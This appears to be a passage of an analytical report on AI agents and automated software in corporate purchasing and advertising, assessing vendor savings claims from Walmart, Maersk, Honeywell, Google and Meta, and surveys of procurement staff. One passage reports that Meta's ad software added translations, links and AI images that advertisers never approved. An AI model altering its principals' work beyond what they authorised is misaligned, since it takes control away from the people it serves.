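The 35-day figure has been misreported more seriously. ProcureCon Supply Chain's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations* describes payment terms of 35 days as "an average 35-day extension". If Walmart had previously paid these suppliers after 20 days, the real extension was 15 days. At 6% interest, holding $1 million for 15 more days is worth about $2,500, and for 35 more days about $5,800, so the mistake would more than double the apparent benefit.

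Walmart then took the chatbot to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and added transport rates, some goods for resale and some mid-sized suppliers. The agreement rate rose to 68% and average savings rose to 3%. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the 3% to Pactum. MIT Sloan Management Review gives savings of 7–10% for the chatbot in the same year, 2023.

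| Stage | Agreement | Average savings | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian pilot | 64% | 1.5% | Academics and a Walmart executive |
| After expansion | 68% | 3% | Academics and a Walmart executive (68%), Pactum (3%) |
| 2023 interviews | Not given | 7–10% | Academics who interviewed Walmart |

The increase from 1.5% to 3% or more doesn't show that the software became better at bargaining, because the countries, goods and suppliers also changed. There may be more room for discounts on transport rates than on shopping carts. The academic figures aren't fully independent, because Michael DeWitt, Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article.

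These numbers are all at least three years old, and the newest claims about Walmart are about suppliers' opinions. In a June interview with Pactum, Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that 80% of Walmart's suppliers preferred negotiating with Pactum's agents and thought the outcome was fair. Pactum's website says that 82% preferred it to a human, and in 2023 the figure was about 75%. The magazine's July issue reports that Walmart uses Pactum at scale for payment terms and discounts, but doesn't include how much Walmart saves. Suppliers may like the chatbot because it replies quickly, but they may also like it because it asks for less than a human buyer would, which would be bad for Walmart.

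### Maersk, Vodafone and Honeywell

Maersk uses a similar chatbot mainly for trucking. Maersk first chooses a haulier for a region, and the chatbot settles the terms when a job comes up. Pactum's co-founder, Martin Rand, says in FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations* that the software contacts local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship reaches port, so nobody has to find trucks in a hurry. A human expert approves the final agreement. Revilla and Saenz report that the software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The agents in *E-Commerce Bench* mostly failed to do this. Maersk has an interest in Pactum's success because its investment arm put money into the company in 2022 (Pulley, 2022, *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?*).

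MIT Sloan Management Review says that Maersk saved 7–8% on $1 billion of annual spending compared with manual negotiation. But this covers all its automated negotiation, including more than 10,000 online auctions in which suppliers underbid one another. An auction can save money without any intelligence in the software. Suppose each seller's lowest acceptable price for a chair is equally likely to be anywhere from $200 to $250, and the price falls until only one seller is left. With *n* sellers, the expected price is

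200 + 50 × 2 / (*n* + 1),

which is $225 with three sellers and $210 with nine. Inviting six more sellers saves 6.7%, close to Maersk's figure, and the software only has to collect the bids.

In July 2021, Vodafone launched a system it had built itself and calls an "autonomous procurement platform". Vodafone says that invited suppliers can use it to respond to requests for proposals and negotiate contracts. TelcoTitans' *Smart shopping* reports that the platform focused on small purchases and might eventually handle a quarter of spending from start to finish. Three and a half years after the launch, Richard Boyce, a Vodafone procurement executive, told Procurement Magazine (2025) that autonomous procurement was still a direction for the future. He expected experts to keep handling radio networks and global brand deals, with AI supporting them. Revilla and Saenz describe Vodafone's negotiation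 of maintenance contracts as semi-autonomous and its savings as significant, but give no figure.

Honeywell, an American industrial company, seems to have gone further. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports more than 2,500 negotiations over payment terms, rebates and discounts, covering nearly $500 million of spending. In one, the software saved $65,000 "with zero buyer involvement". The average negotiation covered about $200,000, which is large for tail spend.

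| Company | What the software negotiates | Who has the last word | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Trucking with suppliers it has already chosen | A human expert | Academics, who interviewed Maersk |
| Vodafone | Maintenance and operations contracts | People, on critical decisions | Academics and Vodafone |
| Honeywell | Payment terms, rebates and discounts | Software, in at least one case | Pactum |
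| Walmart | Replenishment of some low-margin goods | Software, within limits | Academics |

Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports only that Honeywell improved its payment terms by 10%, and Pactum publishes no total for Honeywell's savings. If suppliers used to wait 60 days for payment, they would now wait 66. On $500 million of spending a year, at 6% interest, the extra six days would be worth about $490,000, or 0.1% of the spending. The discounts would add to that, but a reader can't tell by how much.

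### What the savings are measured against

Pactum's totals across customers are more informative. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports more than 50,000 negotiations of this type and more than $21 million in discounts, or about $420 per negotiation. That average includes talks that failed or were only about payment dates. It is less than the $500 a buyer's day might cost, so giving most of this work to people would make little sense. The same page says that paying $1 billion of bills ten days later frees about $27 million. This is extra cash on hand rather than a saving, and at 6% interest it is worth about $1.6 million a year.

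Pactum also reports that 63% of the suppliers it contacts start a negotiation. Walmart's 68% agreement rate is higher, even though not every negotiation ends in a deal. If the 68% is a share of all suppliers approached, as Harvard Business Review reports, Walmart's size probably explains the higher rate, since a small supplier has more to lose by ignoring its biggest customer. A firm with less buying power would probably get fewer replies.

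The main problem with all these savings is that none is compared with what human buyers would have achieved. MIT Sloan Management Review says that most of Walmart's small suppliers were negotiating with the company for the first time. Pactum says that Honeywell's spending "had always gone untouched", and it told Procurement Magazine that most suppliers aren't "being negotiated with at all". A saving of 3% therefore shows only that using a chatbot saves more than not negotiating. It doesn't show whether a junior buyer with an hour for each supplier would have saved more or less.

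Academics report some comparisons with manual negotiation, such as the 7–8% at Maersk and 5% or more on $7 billion of spending at Walmart's international division. But buyers at both companies helped choose which deals to automate and could opt out if, for example, there were too few bidders, so the automated deals were probably the more promising ones. To measure the software's effect, a firm could randomly assign similar suppliers to negotiate with the chatbot, negotiate with a buyer, or stay on standard terms.

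A savings figure can be accurate and still leave out what the firm gave in return, such as the interest it loses by paying a supplier earlier. Some vendors also take their fee out of the savings. Genuine Cable Group, an American company, had this arrangement for the chatbot it was preparing in 2023. The customer pays no fee if the chatbot saves nothing, but the vendor has a reason to measure savings from a high starting price.

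### Effects on purchasing jobs

If most of these suppliers had no buyer to negotiate with, the chatbots mostly took on new work rather than replacing people. The companies' accounts fit this. Pactum says Honeywell's purchasing team stayed the same size, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review, buyers "aren't eliminated" but spend their time finding suppliers, writing scorecards and setting up negotiations. Pactum has a commercial reason to emphasise the unchanged team size, since it sells to the managers whose teams its software might shrink.

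Other automation does take over tasks people were already doing. Pactum says SUEZ, a French water and waste company, used Pactum's software to eliminate 80% of manual reviews of purchase requisitions. This reduces the hours spent on checking, whether the firm cuts jobs or reassigns staff. Automation can also create work. Amazon Science mentions hundreds of people who answer questions from suppliers and others about the ordering system's decisions, and some answers take hundreds of hours.

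Amazon has made large job cuts recently, but the reports don't show how many buyers lost their jobs. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January, according to Fortune (2026). *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) describes cuts in October 2026 that affected teams including customer service, seller support and retail engineering. *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reports hundreds more in December across retail and human resources. Vendor managers may be among those who lost their jobs, but Amazon had automated most of their ordering a decade earlier, so these cuts are poor evidence of how AI agents now affect purchasing jobs.

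The effect on junior staff may take longer to appear. Revilla and Saenz think fears for junior buyers' careers are overblown, because reviewing dozens of repetitive contracts doesn't necessarily make anyone a better negotiator. That is plausible for the contracts, but the car-parts buyers beat the software on new products because they knew people at the suppliers. A junior buyer whose small suppliers all deal with a chatbot will have fewer chances to meet the people who work for them.

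## Advertising budgets divided by software

For years, companies have let software allocate their advertising budgets. Unlike Amazon's ordering system or Walmart's chatbot, an automated advertising campaign starts with one total and divides it among audiences, websites and times of day without human approval. In 2023, more than 80% of Google's advertisers, accounting for 60% of spending, used automated bidding, according to *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024). Most of this software consists of optimising algorithms, and AI agents are a recent addition.

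These budgets are much larger than tail spend. The average brand in Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025), a study by a company that sells advertising measurement, spends $14 million a year on Meta's platforms. If a thousand views cost $10, that buys 1.4 billion views at a cent each. An auction has to choose each ad within 100 milliseconds, according to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), from the trade site PPC Land. No firm would pay for a $30 review of a one-cent purchase, so whether firms delegate buying to software seems to depend more on the size of each purchase than on the size of the budget.

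### How an automated campaign spends the money

Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* lists what the advertiser supplies: a budget, a goal, the conversions to count (actions such as a sale or a sign-up), and usually text, images and videos. Google's software then chooses the audience, the ad and the bid across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other channels. It bids more when a sale looks more likely and spends the budget where it predicts the highest return, according to Google's *Understanding costs in Performance Max campaigns*.

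The software also has to make the budget last. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes a common method, in which the platform takes the most an advertiser is willing to pay for each ad and multiplies it by the same number between 0 and 1. If a shop would pay up to $2 for an ad shown for "office chair" and up to $1 for one shown for "desk lamp", a multiplier of 0.6 lowers these amounts to $1.20 and $0.60. The platform picks the multiplier that keeps total spending within the budget.

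Meta's equivalent is Advantage+. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes its three conditions: one budget for the whole campaign, audience choices that mostly act as suggestions, and permission to show the ads in every Meta placement. Excluding a single placement in the campaign's settings removes the whole campaign from Advantage+. Advertisers can still set firm limits on location and minimum age.

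Within a campaign, Meta moves money in real time between "ad sets", groups of ads that can each have their own audience. Meta's *Advantage Campaign Budget* lets advertisers set a maximum or minimum spend for an ad set, though Meta promises only its best effort to reach the minimum. Advertisers who set each ad set's budget themselves can still let Meta shift up to 20% of it, according to Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*. An ad set with a daily budget of $400 could then spend between $320 and $480. Under both options, Meta allocates money within a total that the advertiser sets.

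### The equal-marginal-return rule

An advertiser gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar spent in each channel returns the same amount. Otherwise, moving a dollar to a channel where it returns more would raise the total return.

Suppose a shop has $1,000 to divide between search ads and video ads. Spending *x* dollars on search returns 20√*x* dollars, and spending *y* dollars on video returns 10√*y*. The next dollar then returns

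search: 10 / √*x*

video: 5 / √*y*.

With $500 in each channel, the next dollar returns 45 cents in search and 22 cents in video, so money should move to search. The returns on the next dollar are equal when √*x* = 2√*y*, or *x* = 4*y*, which means $800 for search and $200 for video. At that split, the last dollar in each channel returns about 35 cents, and the total return is about $707.

Suppose the measurement credits video with twice its true effect. The two channels look identical, so the software splits the money evenly, and the true return falls to about $671. The shop's report would show $894, because it counts the video sales twice. With the best split, the report would have shown only $849, so a manager who relied on the report would prefer the worse split.

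Faster software would only reach the wrong split sooner. A person who started with an even split, spent a month finding out what video achieved and then corrected the split would earn $36 more every month from then on. The software's speed is valuable when the measurement is right, because bids and audiences change all day.

### Credited sales and caused sales

Platforms usually measure an ad's effect by attribution, which credits the ad with sales that follow it. A common rule credits an ad if the customer clicked on it in the past seven days or saw it in the past day. But someone who already has a chair in their online basket may buy it anyway. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) cites large experiments on paid search in which ads brought in people who would have reached the site without them. Crediting software with such sales creates an incentive to target people who are already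 about to buy.

An experiment can separate the sales that the ads caused. The advertiser randomly chooses some people or regions to see no ads, and then calculates

return caused per dollar = (sales with ads − sales without ads) / ad spending.

If a shop spends $5,000 on ads in some regions and sells $120,000 there, compared with $110,000 in equivalent regions without ads, the ads returned $2 in sales per dollar spent. A platform that credited the ads with $20,000 of sales would report $4. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that regional experiments like this also count sales made elsewhere, such as in a physical shop, because they compare total sales.

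Experiments can't guide every bid, however. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025), the company's own paper, treats randomised trials as the ground truth but finds them too noisy and coarse to use alone, so it combines them with attribution models. Cost used to be another obstacle, but Google says an experiment that might once have cost $100,000 can now cost $5,000. If bad measurement wastes 3.6 cents of every dollar spent, as in the example above, a $5,000 test that fixes it pays for itself within a year for a firm spending about $140,000 a year on ads. If the test cost $100,000, the firm would have to spend about $2.8 million a year.

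### Automated campaigns against human-managed ones

*Toward an Integrated Framework for Automated Development and Optimization* (2012) reports an early test in which an automated and a manual Google campaign ran for 17 days with the same keywords and budget. The automated campaign brought more visitors than the manual one to a maker of aluminium railings, but slightly fewer to a web developer. A test with two clients is too small to settle which approach is better, and more visitors don't necessarily mean more sales.

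The platforms' own studies found better results from automated campaigns. Meta reported in 2022 that Advantage+ shopping campaigns cut the cost per purchase by 12% in 15 A/B tests against advertisers' usual campaigns. Google reports that advertisers who adopt Performance Max get 27% more conversions or value at a similar cost per conversion or return on spending. At the same cost per conversion, 27% more conversions requires about 27% more spending, so the figure shows an increase in volume rather than a saving. Nielsen, commissioned by Google, analysed 1.1 million campaigns using a statistical model of sales rather than random assignment. It estimated that the return from Performance Max was 8% higher than that from search-only strategies.

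The main independent evidence comes from Haus, whose clients ran 640 experiments on Meta's ads over 18 months. AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)* explains the usual design, in which the advertiser switches off ads in some regions and compares total sales. Some experiments compared Advantage+ directly with manual campaigns, but Haus doesn't say how many.

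| Comparison | Method | Result for automation | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage+ and usual campaigns | 15 A/B tests | 12% lower cost per purchase | Meta |
| Before and after adopting Performance Max | Internal study | 27% more conversions or value | Google |
| Performance Max and search-only strategies | Statistical model | 8% higher return | Nielsen, for Google |
| Advantage+ and manual campaigns | Regional experiments | 12% lower return | Haus |

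Manual campaigns had a higher return than Advantage+ for 58% of brands, but Meta's own reporting put Advantage+ 2.4% ahead on average. This is the same kind of error as in the worked example, and a firm that followed Meta's figures would have moved money to Advantage+, which did worse for most brands.

The result also depended on when it was measured. Advantage+ was 9% ahead of manual campaigns halfway through the experiments, level with them at the end, and 12% behind after about nine more days of observation, because manual campaigns produced more late sales. An agent that moved the budget at the halfway point would probably have moved it the wrong way. Haus suspects that Advantage+ is so good at finding likely buyers that it shows ads to many people who would have bought anyway.

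The 12% gap is uncertain for two other reasons. Advantage+ campaigns spent 18% less per day, and the first dollars spent usually return more than later ones. If returns grow with the square root of spending, as in the example, the lower spending alone should have given Advantage+ a 10% higher return per dollar, so the underlying gap would be closer to 20%. But the 12% covers only sales on the brands' own websites. Among brands that also sold through shops or Amazon, Advantage+ added slightly more sales there (51% on top of website sales, compared with 43%). Including those sales would shrink the gap to about 7%.

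Haus profits when advertisers doubt the platforms' numbers, and its clients are larger than most advertisers. The results also predate later updates to Meta's ad software. Haus recommends that brands test both types of campaign rather than pick one, since 42% of brands did better with Advantage+. More than a dozen brands that hedged by moving from mainly one type to an even split saw their returns fall by 18% on average.

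One of Haus' tests shows how hard it is to guess which sales an ad caused. Many advertisers keep Google's Performance Max ads out of searches for their own brand, because people who search for a brand already know it. Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* describes a test in which the kitchenware company Caraway compared three groups of US regions. The campaign generated 1.95 times as much revenue when it included brand searches. Google still overstated that campaign's effect by 33%, so Caraway would have lost money by trusting Google's figure as well as by excluding brand searches.

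Meta has since improved its software's objective with Incremental Attribution, a setting that directs a campaign towards sales the ad probably caused. In 2025 this setting beat the standard one in only 43% of Haus' tests, but it did better when Haus repeated the analysis in July 2026.

Tests inside a platform can still mislead. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that Meta's software may show two competing ads to different kinds of people, so one may win because of its audience. An advantage over other advertisers may also be temporary. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, reported in *AiAds* (2019) that its automated system beat manual bidding, but expected the benefit to shrink as more advertisers adopted it, because they all bid in the same auctions.

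### When the seller divides the buyer's money

Google and Meta have a conflict of interest because they sell the advertising that their software buys. The platform earns money even when an ad is shown to someone who would have bought anyway, and it usually reports how well the ad did. It also has no reason to move spending to another company's platform. Google's Performance Max can move a dollar from YouTube to Search but not to Meta, even if Meta would return more. If two companies owned the two channels in the worked example, neither company's software would correct the split.

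*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey of the theory, describes a model in which a platform earns less if it makes all advertisers use a bidding agent whose goal is set as a marginal limit than if they use one whose goal is set as a target. It earns less because advertisers understate their values when the platform can change the auction's rules later.

A target for average return can also cost the advertiser a lot. Suppose the returns in the worked example are profits before the cost of the ads. The shop then makes the most profit by spending $125 ($100 on search and $25 on video), which returns $250. Beyond that, each extra dollar returns less than a dollar. If the shop instead sets a target of at least $1 returned per dollar on average, software that spends as much as it can will spend $500 and return exactly $500, leaving the shop with no profit and giving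 the platform four times the revenue.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that platforms charge advertisers less to reach people who seem well matched to an ad, because irrelevant ads may drive users away. This limits the conflict, but it protects the platform's users better than the advertiser's budget. Bergemann and colleagues quote a 2020 report in which the UK's competition authority discusses automated bidding as one of the tools available to platforms with market power.

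Advertisers have long complained that Performance Max is a "black box", according to MediaPost's *Google Addresses Ad Platform*. Google replies in *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* that a channel's average return can be misleading because the software works with marginal returns. This is correct. If the first $100 spent on search earns $500 but the next dollar would earn only 50 cents, that dollar should go to a video channel where it would earn $1, even though search has the better average. But advertisers can't check marginal returns from a report of averages. Those returns also depend on Google's attribution, so the argument doesn't answer the complaint about measurement.

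Google's more useful replies are controls and tests that let advertisers exclude brands and search terms, see results by channel, and run experiments. Some evidence also suggests that advertisers shouldn't leave everything to one campaign. In a programme that Google ran with the measurement company Fospha in late 2025, 25 retail brands that spread their money more widely across Google's channels did better than a matched comparison group (PPC Land, 2026). The brands weren't assigned at random and received three months of support, which may explain part of the gain.

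### AI agents that buy across platforms

An AI agent working for the advertiser could compare Google with Meta and move money between them. Platforms have been making this easier since late 2025. Amazon began testing a connection that lets outside agents use its advertising system, and X now gives agents 23 tools, ten of which can change a live account. Campaigns that agents create on X start paused, so someone has to switch them on. The industry body IAB Tech Lab has published a design in which a "Portfolio Manager" agent divides the budget and sits above specialist agents for television, mobile apps and other channels.

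Most agents have less authority than the older algorithms. Rijo wrote in August 2026 that nearly all the agentic advertising systems released so far either recommend actions or wait for approval, the first and second degrees of handover. The older Performance Max and Advantage+ have operated at the third degree for years.

Some agents have begun to spend real money. In *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering them* (Rijo, 2026), a small wellness brand reports that software planned and bought a $25,000 television campaign that returned five times its cost. Since June, an agency has used buying agents for a supermarket on a platform run by PubMatic, which reports more than 80 autonomous campaigns. *Faster Buying Won't Fix Programmatic Waste* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a test by the agency Butler/Till and iHeartMedia in which agents handled a four-week audio campaign worth just under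 $10,000. The advertiser paid 42% less than usual per thousand impressions. In France, a carmaker's video campaign took 70% less time to set up, according to the advertising technology company Magnite in *Magnite's first EMEA agentic test cuts CTV setup time 70%* (Rijo, 2026).

These results mostly concern cheaper media and less work. A 42% lower price buys 72% more impressions for the same money, but the published figures don't show whether those impressions caused more sales. The television campaign's fivefold return is based on credited sales, which can include purchases that would have happened without the ads. If half the buyers would have bought anyway, the true return was two and a half times the cost. No published test has randomly assigned budgets to either an agent or a human buyer. *DARA* (2026) trained a language model to divide advertising budgets and found that it beat other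 methods, but the tests used company data and a simulation.

Late sales are a problem for agents too. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists this delay among the difficulties of building a trustworthy agent, along with confident mistakes and too many alerts. Georgia-Pacific, an American paper company, decided in August not to hand this kind of buying to agents yet, though not because it thought them incapable.

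Advertising agencies also worry about inference costs. One agency found that an employee had used 1.5 million tokens in a day, and others now set daily caps. At $5 per million tokens, that employee's usage would cost $7.50, which is trivial compared with a $25,000 campaign. The cost becomes serious only if many agents run all day or use much more expensive models.

### Meta's plan for full automation

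Meta wants to automate the rest of the campaign too. In June 2026 it announced an "end-to-end" set of tools that would need only context and guidance from advertisers (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). In October it added agents to Ads Manager, its campaign software (Engage, 2026, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*). It was still testing other features, including better conversational guidance (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). Amazon is moving in the same direction with campaigns that combine kinds of ad buying that used to be separate (Shields, 2026, *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*).

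Meta has automated budget allocation more fully than ad creation. Agencies complain that its software has added translations, links and AI-generated images that they never agreed to, and one agency, Exverus, took live ads down. Under terms that took effect on 30 October 2026, advertisers are solely responsible for such changes, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits from Oct 30* (Rijo, 2026). Advertisers that let Meta's software edit their ads therefore still need someone to check them.

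### What marketers still decide

Marketers still set the total budget, choose the goal, and usually divide the money between companies such as Google and Meta. They can also cap spending on parts of a campaign and exclude certain searches. In a survey by the advertising company StackAdapt, 90% of marketers were comfortable with AI making suggestions but only 50% with it acting autonomously (*Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*, Rijo, 2026). Many of them may already use automated bidding without thinking of it as autonomous AI.

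The platforms also influence the total budget. When an advertiser sets up a Performance Max campaign, Google suggests up to three daily budgets and forecasts what each would achieve. It calls the lowest its recommended minimum and says that a higher one will make the campaign more effective. Advertisers should calculate the total separately, because software that only divides the money is not designed to leave any of it unspent. In the worked example, even the best way to divide $1,000 loses $293 if the returns are profits.

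Marketers also decide what a sale is worth. Google lets advertisers bid more for new customers, based on the advertiser's own estimate of each customer's value. If a chair shop enters $100 for each new customer when the true figure is $20, the software will overpay for every one, while its reports still show the campaign meeting its goal.

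## What surveys of purchasing staff report

Amazon, Walmart and Google's advertisers show how far some buyers have gone, but not how common this is. Surveys of purchasing staff are the main evidence on that, and their results differ widely. In 2026, 80% of the leaders in one survey said they used AI agents, while in another only 6% had agents negotiating purchases. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys count as use.

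### Trying agents, using them and letting them buy

CIPS (2026), the professional body for buyers, found that 48% of organisations were planning to invest in AI and that their expectations had become more cautious. Those plans need not involve agents. CIPS surveyed more than 500 procurement and supply leaders in November and December 2025, with support from GEP, which sells procurement software. Only 7% of respondents were in the Americas and 31% were in Africa and the Middle East, so the figures are hard to compare with surveys of large Western companies.

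Ardent Partners' *AI Rising 2026* (2026) reports that 58% of 311 chief procurement officers and other senior leaders were using or piloting AI. CPO Rising's *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1 (State of Procurement AI Series)* (2026) names the software companies ORO Labs and Fairmarkit as sponsors. In ORO Labs' own survey of 200 procurement leaders, published in December 2026, 80% said they used AI agents. Agents are only one kind of AI, so the second figure should be lower. The surveys differ in sample and date, and probably also in what they count as "use".

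Respondents may also be unsure what counts as an agent. Food Logistics' *Pressure on Procurement Higher Than Usual* reports that 73% of respondents to ORO's 2025 survey were already deploying agents, but only 49% clearly understood how agentic AI works. At least 24% were therefore deploying something they didn't clearly understand, and they may have called it an agent because the vendor did. The rise from 73% to 80% could easily be chance, since each sample had only about 200 people, so it isn't good evidence of growth.

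Regular use seems to be much rarer than these figures suggest. ORO Labs' *From Agents to Agentic Orchestration* describes a roundtable of senior procurement leaders at which only a minority had agents in production. This was only one group, but the company had no obvious reason to understate the number.

Few large companies let AI agents negotiate with suppliers. The research firm Foundry surveyed 240 procurement leaders at large companies in January and February 2026, in a study sponsored by the procurement software vendor Zycus. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) reports that 82% were open to AI agents negotiating purchases for them, while 6%, or about 14 firms, already had agents doing so. Those firms may still have a person approve each deal. Foundry also asked about autonomous operation from start to finish, but its report treats the figure as an aspirational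 upper bound because the answers on governance and results didn't support it.

BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, based on a 2026 survey of more than 200 technology buyers, describes three modes of using AI agents. These match the first three degrees of handover, from advice only to acting alone within limits. A clear majority of companies kept a human in control. The most common organisational barrier was trust in autonomous decisions, cited by 71%, while 53% cited accountability for what agents do.

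In March and April 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Only 18% had fully defined when AI can operate autonomously and when it needs human approval, according to Gibson (2026), in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*. This was the lowest figure for any of the seven organisational changes that Gartner asked about. Agents at the other organisations aren't necessarily unsupervised, since managers may approve everything out of habit.

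The software review company G2 surveyed 1,038 people who make or influence business purchases about how much authority they would give AI agents. In its *2026 Buyer Behavior Report* (2026), 21% would limit agents to research, and 47% would also accept recommendations but leave every final decision to people. Only 9% were comfortable with agents buying within approved limits, and 2% with agents making purchases that nobody had approved in advance.

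| What respondents reported | Share | Sample and date | Sponsor or supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to invest in AI | 48% | 500+ procurement and supply leaders, late 2025 (CIPS) | GEP |
| Using or piloting AI | 58% | 311 procurement leaders, published 2026 (Ardent Partners) | ORO Labs and Fairmarkit |
| Using AI agents | 80% | 200 procurement leaders, published December 2026 | ORO Labs |
| Having agents negotiate purchases | 6% | 240 procurement leaders, early 2026 (Jain) | Zycus |
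| Having full rules on when AI may act alone | 18% | 213 procurement executives, spring 2026 (Gibson) | Gartner |
| Comfortable with agents buying within guardrails or without pre-approval | 11% | 1,038 business buyers, June 2026 (G2) | G2 |

The last row records what people would accept, which depends on the wording of the question. When G2 asked the same buyers what they would let an agent handle, 31% chose purchases from approved vendors and 28% chose routine renewals. A list of approved vendors is a guardrail, so 31% and 11% look contradictory. Some buyers may have taken "handle" to mean preparing a purchase for their signature. Others may dislike autonomous buying in general but not mind an agent renewing an existing subscription.

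Another common flaw is combining current use with planned use. G2's headline figure is that 61% of buyers "currently use or plan to use" agents in software buying, which groups a firm that runs agents every day with one that hopes to try them next year.

### The ORO Labs figures on savings

In the ORO Labs survey, 23% of the 200 respondents coordinated their agents across at least four core processes. The survey's figures for savings were 43% for firms with no agents, 46% for those with uncoordinated agents and 76% for those with coordinated ones. These are presumably the shares of firms that reported savings, because a 76% cut in purchasing costs is implausible. Walmart's 3%, by contrast, is the amount it saved on the spending its chatbot negotiated.

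If the 23% is a share of all respondents, the groups are roughly these:

| Group | Firms | Firms reporting savings |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 40 | 17 (43%) |
| Uncoordinated agents | 114 | 52 (46%) |
| Coordinated agents | 46 | 35 (76%) |

The three-point gap between the first two groups is too uncertain to show whether uncoordinated agents help. The margin of error is about 18 points either way, and one more firm without agents reporting savings would have nearly closed the gap. When the last two groups are combined, about 54% of firms with agents reported savings, compared with 43% of those without, which looks like a modest success for agents in general.

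The 30-point gap between coordinated and uncoordinated agents is too large to blame on chance, but it still doesn't show that coordination causes savings. Firms chose whether to coordinate, and the ones that did probably had better data, larger budgets and more capable managers to begin with. Suppose that 85% of well-run purchasing departments report savings and only 35% of the rest do, whatever software they use. If 82% of the firms with coordinated agents are well run, 22% of those with uncoordinated agents and 16% of those with none, the results are exactly

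coordinated: 0.82 × 85% + 0.18 × 35% = 76%

uncoordinated: 0.22 × 85% + 0.78 × 35% = 46%

no agents: 0.16 × 85% + 0.84 × 35% = 43%.

In this example, coordination has no effect. Causation could also run the other way, because a department that has just saved money finds it easier to get a budget for more software.

The definition of a coordinated firm also requires agents in at least four processes, so a firm with two agents that work together perfectly doesn't qualify. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of coordinating agents with the effect of having more of them. A fairer comparison would be between firms with four connected agents and firms with four unconnected ones. Better still, a large company could connect the agents in half of its divisions, chosen at random, and compare what each half paid for similar goods.

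ORO Labs sells the coordination software, which it calls orchestration, and was already presenting it in its 2025 survey release as the way to "bring order to the chaos". The answers may still be accurate, and an outside company, Prodege, collected the 2025 responses. But a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which comparison to put in the headline. Leaders who paid for a coordination system also have a reason to report that it saved money.

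Gartner's survey has a similar weakness. Organisations that were more ready for AI, meaning they had redesigned roles and written down their purchasing rules, were nearly three times as likely to get high value from it (36% compared with 13%), but good management could explain both the readiness and the value. BCG found that full deployments gave better internal results than pilots, but firms tend to expand the pilots that worked, which could explain the difference.

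The surveys without a procurement software sponsor report less favorable results on savings. Gibson reports that AI delivered less value in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in the other areas Gartner asked about. BCG's respondents reported faster work and less manual effort more often than better negotiation results. In a separate survey of 101 chief procurement officers, Gartner (2026) found that individual productivity gains weren't yet improving results for teams or companies. When an agent saves a buyer two hours on a bid comparison, the firm pays less only if she uses that time for something like getting another quote.

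### The wait after choosing a vendor

Faster comparison also helps less if later steps delay the purchase. G2 asked software buyers what causes delays between selecting a vendor and completing the purchase. The most common answers were IT security review (39%), budget approval (32%) and implementation planning (25%). At enterprises, which G2 defines as companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, the figure for security review was 50%.

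These percentages suggest that letting an agent place the order would often save little time, although they count buyers rather than days and the question leaves out the time spent choosing. If a purchase takes ten days of research, 30 of security review and ten of budget approval, an agent that finishes the research in an hour shortens the total from 50 days to about 40. Giving the agent a budget in advance could save ten more. The security review would still take 30 days, because an approved budget doesn't show whether the vendor will keep customer data safe.

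In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026), the head of the compliance software company Drata says one review can mean checking a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements. This has taken weeks of emails and questionnaires by hand, and he says an agent cuts it to minutes. The agent quotes the passage in the vendor's documents that supports each conclusion. A reviewer can then quickly check that the passage exists, but not that it's true, unless it comes from an outside auditor's report. Drata sells this kind of software, so its estimate of the time saved needs an independent test.

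Software that needs a security review is also an exception to the rule that small purchases are the safest to hand over to an agent. A $400 subscription with access to customer records could cost the firm many times its price. The possible loss depends on what data the software can access, so a spending limit alone is a poor way to decide which software an agent may buy. G2's finding has little bearing on purchases of chairs or paper, which need no security review.

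Finance staff also want more say in software purchases. According to G2's *AI Is Reshaping How B2B Software Deals Are Won and Lost* (2026), the share of buyers reporting that finance took part in software decisions rose from 31% to 46% in a year, and 49% had seen their chief financial officer veto a purchase that the buying team had already approved. If an AI agent signed as soon as the team agreed, the chief financial officer would have to cancel a contract to stop the purchase.

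### Forecasts and what they count as handled

In the best-known forecast, which goes much further than anything in these surveys, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028, 90% of buying between businesses would be "AI agent intermediated", pushing more than $15 trillion of spending through AI agent exchanges. The announcement doesn't define "intermediated", but Gartner's *AI's Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think* predicts that procurement will shift to autonomous transactions between machines, which suggests that agents would complete the purchase. Digital Commerce 360 reported the 2028 forecast as 90% of purchases being "handled by AI agents".

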